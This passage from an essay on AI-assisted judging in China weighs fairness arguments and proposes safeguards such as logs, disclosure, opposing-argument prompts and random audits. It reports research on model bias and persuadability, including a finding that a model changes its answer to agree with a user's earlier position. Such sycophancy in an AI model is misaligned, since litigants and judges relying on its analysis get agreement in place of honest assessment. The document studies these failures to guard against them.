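The American law professor Eugene Volokh offers a different basis for legitimacy in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He argues that if a system reliably produces opinions that informed readers find sound, we should accept it, however it produces them. Chen and colleagues quote him as asking only whether AI judges are "at least as fair as human judges," not whether they are perfectly fair.

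This is a hard test for critics of AI because judges' decisions on bail and sentencing vary so much. Software is also easier to check for racial bias. A court can give a model the same case twice, once with a white defendant and once with a Black one, and repeat this thousands of times. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan points out that nobody can reliably test a human judge this way.

The test is weak because a language model can generate equally fluent arguments for Lin and for Zhao. If informed readers find each judgment sound when they read it alone, the court cannot use their approval to determine which result is right.

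A supporter of Volokh's approach can reply that a skilled human judge could also write both opinions, and that the solution is a better test. Readers could see the whole file and both drafts, then choose between the results without knowing who wrote which. Where the facts can later be checked, the court could also measure accuracy directly. This reply succeeds for many disputes. If such tests showed that a system made fewer mistakes than judges, that would be a strong reason to use it, because a wrong judgment would cost Lin 500,000 yuan even if the judge had listened kindly.

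But Lin could not tell from a good average record whether her own case was one of the exceptions. Suppose the system is wrong in 3% of cases and judges in 6%. Using the system halves the number of people who wrongly lose, but the rest still need a way to show that their cases were decided wrongly. Accuracy is therefore a reason to prefer one decision method over another, but it doesn't remove the need for an appeal that can find the system's mistakes.

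### Someone who answers and someone who listens

Other scholars object that a focus on accuracy ignores what a court owes the person before it. Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman argue that an AI adjudicator may cause a distinct harm if people cannot understand it. They also warn of "faux explanations", which satisfy people without being true. Winter examines AI judging against three principles of liberal democracy: equal treatment, transparency and judicial independence. Each partly concerns who can hold the court to account, since citizens cannot do so without knowing what shaped its decisions.

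Defenders of AI can answer that human reasoning is opaque too, since a judge cannot hand over a record of every influence on a decision. The legal scholar Aziz Huq writes that judges' discretion has had "dismaying and socially destructive effects". In a system like Shenzhen's, a named judge also remains answerable for the judgment. These are good arguments against banning AI from court but weaker ones for secrecy, because the judge's responsibility does not help Lin find out what the software contributed.

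An older argument concerns dignity. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that adjudication differs from other ways of settling disputes because the affected party takes part by presenting "proofs and reasoned arguments". He argued that anything that destroys the meaning of that participation destroys the integrity of the process. Jeremy Waldron similarly argues that legal procedure respects people by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. If a machine cannot respond to reasons, presenting arguments to it is not meaningful participation.

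The premise has become harder to defend. Chen and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which distracting, ungrammatical text cut the accuracy of some reading programs from over 75% to 7%, but those programs were far weaker than current models. In the Irish appeals research mentioned earlier, better legal arguments significantly influenced leading models. If Fuller's concern is that a party's arguments should be able to change the result, a model can meet it, whether or not it understands those arguments as a person does.

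A human judge can also fail Fuller's test, for example when the list of issues is written as if there was a loan before Lin has spoken. The judge's presence then makes her participation look meaningful when it is not, so human-washing can harm dignity as well as accuracy. Perhaps a hearing before a human matters even when it changes nothing, because it gives Lin recognition by another person. But a court that listens to her only for this reason is treating her as someone to console rather than someone who might be right.

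Arguments about rights should also not depend on public perceptions. *Bias in adjudication and the promise of AI* argues that greater accuracy and consistency do not settle whether AI is compatible with the right to a fair trial in Europe, partly because AI may damage people's perceptions of the procedure. The 2026 experiments suggest that a brief human review would repair most people's perceptions. If bad perceptions were the main objection, a court could satisfy the right to a fair trial by adding such a review, and the right would be of little use to Lin.

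### Fairness as uniformity

China's official account of fairness gives more weight to treating all cases alike. According to Papagianneas and Junius, this consistency serves the legitimacy of the party-state, social stability and convenience for court users. One slogan of the judicial reforms is to "make people feel justice and fairness in every judicial case", so the aim is partly for people to perceive the courts as fair.

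The best argument for uniformity is that arbitrary variation is a serious injustice. If two people commit the same theft and one gets a longer prison sentence because of which judge was on duty, the harsher judge's courtesy and careful reasons do not make up for it. Uniform rules also make it harder for judges to favour friends or take bribes. People who have seen courts favour those with connections may reasonably care more about uniformity than about a long hearing, and the American experiments do not show that they are mistaken.

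However, a court that aims for uniformity must still decide which cases are alike. Zhao and Lin are both asking for consistency, but Zhao wants the court to treat Lin like nine borrowers who lost, and Lin wants it to treat her like someone who received an investment. If the software compares every entrusted investment with loans, it treats all such defendants consistently but wrongly.

A supporter of the official view can answer that a uniform mistake is easier to repair. If 100 judges make different errors, a superior has to find each one, but correcting a faulty search once fixes it for every later case. This is a real advantage of software, but it depends on somebody noticing the fault, and Lin is better placed to do so than a court leader who has never heard of the restaurant. Yet in the ideology Papagianneas and Junius describe, the Party determines what is fair and litigants have little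 standing to dispute it, so correction has to come from internal supervision, which can miss a fault in the pattern itself.

Papagianneas and Junius caution against judging Chinese courts by a purely Western idea of fairness. Their warning helps explain why China adopted this technology so readily, but it does not make contestability a foreign standard. China's Civil Procedure Law lets the parties help define the dispute, debate it and appeal, and some Chinese scholars want parties to be able to question the system's output. Chen and Li argue that the law itself needs such challenges, because it guides conduct through rules but also changes in response to reasons, many of which come from lawyers. If software settles disputes by the pattern of past judgments and fewer lawyers contest that pattern, courts may become more consistent but lose one way of learning that a rule is wrong.

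## Which safeguards would make human review effective?

Most people accept a decision that a human signs after only a brief review, so public approval doesn't show whether judges catch the software's mistakes. Five safeguards could help: recording the judge's view before the software's output appears, logging the output and the judge's edits, showing the parties the output in time to answer it, having the system argue the other side, and having different judges decide a random sample of cases again. The evidence for these safeguards is mostly indirect, because it comes more from lay people, students and models than from judges who use a drafting system.

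### Recording the judge's view first

This safeguard is meant to reduce judges' deference to the system. In Lin's case, the judge would read the file and then write a sentence or two on each disputed issue, such as whether the parties agreed on a loan. The system would lock the entry and only then release its analysis. The judge could still change that view, but would have to add a line explaining why.

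If the judge has already read a summary that omits Zhao's voice message, the judge's supposedly independent view will omit it too. The judge therefore has to write the entry before seeing the summary and the list of issues. This adds a lot of work, because summaries save much of the reading time. Writing for five minutes in each of a Shenzhen judge's 744 cases would take 62 hours a year, and reading every file in full first would take far longer. A court could require the entry only where the parties dispute the facts.

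In Agudo and colleagues' experiment, people who judged first often abandoned an accurate view once they saw a wrong rating, so having judges record their view before they see the AI's output may do little to stop them from deferring to it. The record would at least let a court measure how often judges move towards the output, and whether they are right to.

### Keeping a log of output and edits

Without a log, nobody can reconstruct what the software contributed. A useful log would hold the extracted facts, the search terms, the similar cases, the prompts, every draft, the judge's changes and the model version. Shenzhen's system already keeps some of this, and Brazil requires an automatic record, so keeping such a log is probably not very difficult technically. In the Chubut robbery case, a log could have shown whether the chatbot wrote the disputed passage or only tidied it.

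Logs work as a safeguard only if someone reads them. A court could search them for judgments that a judge signed within a minute of receiving the draft, or signed after reading the summary without opening the evidence. Neither pattern proves carelessness, since the judge may have read a paper copy, but both would help reviewers decide which cases to examine. Logs can also show how judges use a tool. The JudgeGPT logs, for example, show how training changed the way judges used it.

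### Showing the parties the output in time

Lin knows about the voice message, but the judge may not. A week before the hearing, the court could send both parties the label, the extracted facts, the list of issues and the similar cases, and invite corrections. It could keep the judge's prompts and drafts private to protect deliberation. If a fifth of cases produced an objection that took the judge 15 minutes, the judge would spend an average of three more minutes per case, in addition to the week's delay.

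The timing of human review matters because early mistakes carry forward. *JurisBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the stages of a Chinese civil case: classifying the claim, identifying the disputed issues, writing the reasons and determining the result. The models did markedly worse when they worked through the whole sequence, because errors at one stage fed into the next.

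A bad summary of the hearing can also make a judgment less accurate. In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play the judge and both parties in 30 real Chinese cases. Another language model then scored how closely each judgment matched the real one. Replacing only the model that summarised the hearing with a much smaller one cut the score from 5.47 to 5.00. Withholding the facts the court had established cut it to 4.95. Scores assigned by a model are rough, but these suggest that the parties should check the summary as well as the final judgment.

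### Having the system argue the other side

Before drafting reasons for deciding in Zhao's favour, the system could produce its best short argument for Lin, with links to the evidence. The judge would then have to answer that argument in the judgment. This might take five minutes. The safeguard addresses Liu's "echo of bias", in which a fluent draft entrenches a mistaken provisional decision.

Some evidence shows how strongly a one-sided argument can influence a model. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, asked models to decide appeals from the facts alone, then gave them an argument for the opposite result. Between 7% and 93% of decisions changed, depending on the model. Human judges may react differently. The real judges had also disagreed on these appeals, so a changed answer was not necessarily a better one.

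The experiment also suggests that it is safer for a court to request the opposing argument in a separate session. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% to 18% of trials when given only the argument, but in 55% to 66% when the conversation also contained its earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. If a judge objects in the middle of a chat, the model may therefore agree without analyzing the objection.

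Judges could also come to treat this step as a formality. If no judge changes a provisional view after reading hundreds of opposing arguments, the court should find out whether the arguments are weak or the judges are ignoring them.

### Deciding a random sample again

A court could adopt all these measures and still not know how many of its judgments are wrong. To find out, it could draw closed cases at random and give them to judges who had not worked on them. These judges would receive the full file and a recording of the hearing, but not the software's output or the original judgment.

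Suppose the fresh judges disagree with the result in 20 of 400 cases, or 5%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.021

The rate of disagreement across the whole court is probably between about 3% and 7%. The size of the court hardly affects this range. At four hours per case, the audit would take 1,600 hours, less than one judge's working year.

Measuring rare errors requires much larger samples. A fault that affects one judgment in 200 would appear about twice in a sample of 400, and would have a 13% chance of not appearing at all. Yet in a court that closes as many cases as Shenzhen's, it would affect nearly 3,900 a year. Estimating a rate of 0.5% to within a tenth of a percentage point would require reviewing about 19,000 cases, a year's work for 38 judges.

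An audit can also miss errors concentrated in one group. Suppose a tenth of defendants have no lawyer, and fresh judges would disagree with 10% of the judgments in their cases and 5% of the rest. A random sample of 400 cases would include about 40 without a lawyer. Fresh judges would disagree with about four of those, compared with two at the lower rate, and chance could easily explain that difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the court could sample the groups separately, taking about 435 cases from each, or 870 in total. A single random sample would need about 4,350 cases to include 435 without a lawyer.

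Disagreement also doesn't always indicate an error. Two magistrates in Houston often decided similar cases differently even without software. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of two legal arguments was more persuasive, and the graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs.

A panel could review the 20 disagreements without knowing which result was the original. If it found the original judge wrong in eight, the fresh judge wrong in five and both results defensible in seven, the audit would have found original errors in 2% of the 400 cases, although the judges disagreed in 5%. The panel should also check some of the 380 agreements, because two judges can make the same mistake. A matching sample of cases decided without the software would show whether AI had made any difference.

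The random check of default judgments in Los Angeles found defects the court had missed, which shows that such audits can work. An audit should also lead to correction. For example, if the panel concludes that Lin never borrowed the money, the court should reopen her case.

### Testing the software before judges use it

A court can detect some of an AI system's faults before a judge sees its output, for example by changing a legally irrelevant detail in an old case and checking whether the output changes.

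#### JudiFair

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 16 language models on JudiFair, a dataset of 177,100 sets of case facts built from 1,100 Chinese judicial documents. They changed one of 65 attributes at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the level of the court or whether the trial was broadcast, and asked each model to sentence the defendant. They left out cases where an attribute could matter legally, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

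They tested 15 of the models at the setting that minimises randomness. On average, changing an attribute altered the sentence in more than 15% of documents. To check for bias in a consistent direction, Hu and colleagues made 96 comparisons for each model. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of these would look significant by chance. The probability of k or more chance results among N comparisons, with threshold τ, is

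p = Σ C(N, l) τˡ (1 − τ)ᴺ⁻ˡ, summed from l = k to N

If the 96 comparisons were independent, 12 or more significant results would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Fourteen of the 15 models showed more bias than chance could plausibly explain.

Where these biases appeared, they tended to resemble those of human judges, with milder sentences for women and harsher ones for people with rural household registration. Models that predicted the real sentences more accurately were also more biased, probably because they had learned the courts' prejudices as well as their rules. No model was very accurate, and the average error was about 65 months.

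A court could run the same test on its own system. *JustEva* (2025) describes a toolkit that connects to a model and applies JudiFair automatically, or uses data the court supplies. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026) praises JudiFair's method but notes that it covers only Chinese law and one aspect of trustworthiness. Accuracy needs separate tests for each task. In *ChJGBench* (2026), which tests the writing of Chinese judgments, the best score was 0.98 for the criminal charge but only 0.61 for the fine.

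#### Does the stronger advocate win?

The main experiment by Suttle and Lillis used 15 divided appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote short arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups acted as judges. Advocates argued randomly assigned sides, so each should have won about half the time if only the merits mattered. Stronger advocates won 58% to 71% of the time on average, and the strongest beat the weakest in 63% to 91% of trials.

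| Model acting as judge | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Result changes when the order of arguments is reversed | Result changes after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73–79% | 16–18% | 11–18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 66–73% | 11% | 7–11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68–73% | 14–17% | 17–19% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 83–91% | 16–24% | 74–76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63–67% | 58% | 82% |

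The last row shows why a court should not rely on one test. GPT-5 nano seems to resist strong advocates, but it probably cannot tell good arguments from bad ones, since reversing the order of the arguments changed most of its decisions. Judges should respond to good arguments, and the study had no human judges for comparison, so it cannot show that models are too easily persuaded. The effect of order is harder to defend than the effect of advocacy, because Lin's chances should not depend on whether the model reads her argument first.

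#### Does public opinion change the award?

*LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, by Xie, He and colleagues, used 10,000 Chinese labour judgments and 309,642 comments from the video platform Douyin. Five models set the compensation in each case, first with instructions to follow only labour law, then with statistics on public opinion, such as the share of negative comments. The table shows how far the average award exceeded the real one.

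| Model | Before opinion data | After opinion data |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 40% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82% | 165% |
| ChatGLM-4-9B | 126% | 146% |
| farui-plus, a legal model | 85% | 287% |

The figure for farui-plus depends heavily on one of nine occupational groups, low-skilled elementary workers, whose awards rose to almost 17 times the real amount. Without that group, its average excess goes from 91% to 127%. A more basic problem with the experiment is that the opinion data "replaced the original judicial context" in the instructions, as Xie and colleagues write. Some of the change may therefore come from losing that context rather than from public opinion.

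#### Have newer models been checked?

Researchers have checked some newer models, but not the strongest ones of late 2026. JudiFair used mostly small and medium-sized models that did not reason before answering. A DeepSeek reasoning model did not do significantly better, and newer models in the sample were no fairer than older ones. In the simulated civil trials, telling the newer Kimi-K2.5 to consider public opinion lowered its score from 5.47 to 5.14, and telling it instead to close cases efficiently lowered it to 4.89. These scores measure closeness to the real judgment, so they do not show which party benefited.

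Other results are mixed. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up to *Judge AI*, found that GPT-5 applied the correct law in every version of a car accident dispute, while human judges did so 52% of the time. But the case had a legally correct answer, which many sentencing decisions don't. In Sierra Liu's *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), five models, including two versions of GPT-5, ordered a prestigious company to pay roughly 1.6 to 3 times as much as an ordinary one on the same facts. Each figure averages only about ten answers.

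None of these studies tested the systems built by Shenzhen's courts or the SPC. Courts need to test their own systems, as one comment on the SPC's draft opinion proposed, and repeat the tests whenever they change the underlying model.

### What could go wrong with the safeguards?

Logs can become another way to supervise judges, as the records of Jiangxi's "e-assistant" could. If leaders treat a changed view as weakness or a heavily edited draft as defiance, judges will write vague entries and leave drafts unedited, and the safeguard would then increase deference. A court could remove judges' names before auditors see the logs, bar the use of logs in performance assessments, and delete provisional views once the time for appeals and audits has passed. Deletion is the safest of these because leaders can break a promise not to look at the logs.

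Extra steps also use some of the time the software saves. If Shenzhen's software saves 80 minutes per case, as the court's own averages could imply, then five minutes for the judge's entry, five for the opposing argument and three for the parties' corrections would use about a sixth of that. If judges also spent 40 extra minutes reading the file before the summary, two-thirds of the saving would disappear. This is a good reason to reserve full reading for disputed cases, but a weaker reason to skip review altogether, since quick decisions are of little benefit if they are wrong.

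Parties without lawyers may be unable to use what the court discloses. Lin might not realise that the label "private lending" affects what Zhao has to prove, but Zhao's lawyer would see it at once. The court could ask her plain questions, such as whether any message is missing, and show her the system's best argument for her side. Some people would still not respond. Courts should not treat their silence as agreement, and audits should include enough of these cases to detect a problem.

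### Who could audit China's courts?

An auditor must be able to publish embarrassing results, but every plausible auditor in China depends on the party-state in some way. The SPC has the authority and data to audit these systems, but it promotes them and has built one itself. The procuratorate already supervises the courts and would be a reasonable auditor for a loan dispute like Lin's, but a poor one for criminal cases, where prosecutors are a party and may use the same software.

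University researchers have shown more independence. JudiFair, many of whose authors work at Tsinghua, reported severe unfairness in models from both China and the United States. But that study used existing court documents and models the researchers could access themselves. To audit judgments, they would need complete files, and a court could withdraw its cooperation after a bad result. Tsinghua's Institute for Internet Justice also helped to write Shenzhen's guidelines on AI agents, so the university could end up auditing practices it had advised on.

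Good procedures can make up for some of the missing independence. A court could publish a numbered list of eligible cases, then use a later public lottery to select the sample, so that nobody could choose easy cases. Judges from another province could decide the sampled cases again, and a university could publish the results using a method fixed in advance.

Such an audit would be most credible for ordinary disputes. If Papagianneas is right that the party-state mainly wants to intervene where its own interests are at stake, it has good reason to want accurate figures on loans and traffic accidents, but much less reason to allow an honest audit of politically sensitive cases. The court should therefore publish how many cases it excludes. If it removes 40 from a sample of 400 and the fresh judges disagree with 20 of the remaining judgments, the disagreement rate for the full sample could be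 anywhere from 5% to 15%.
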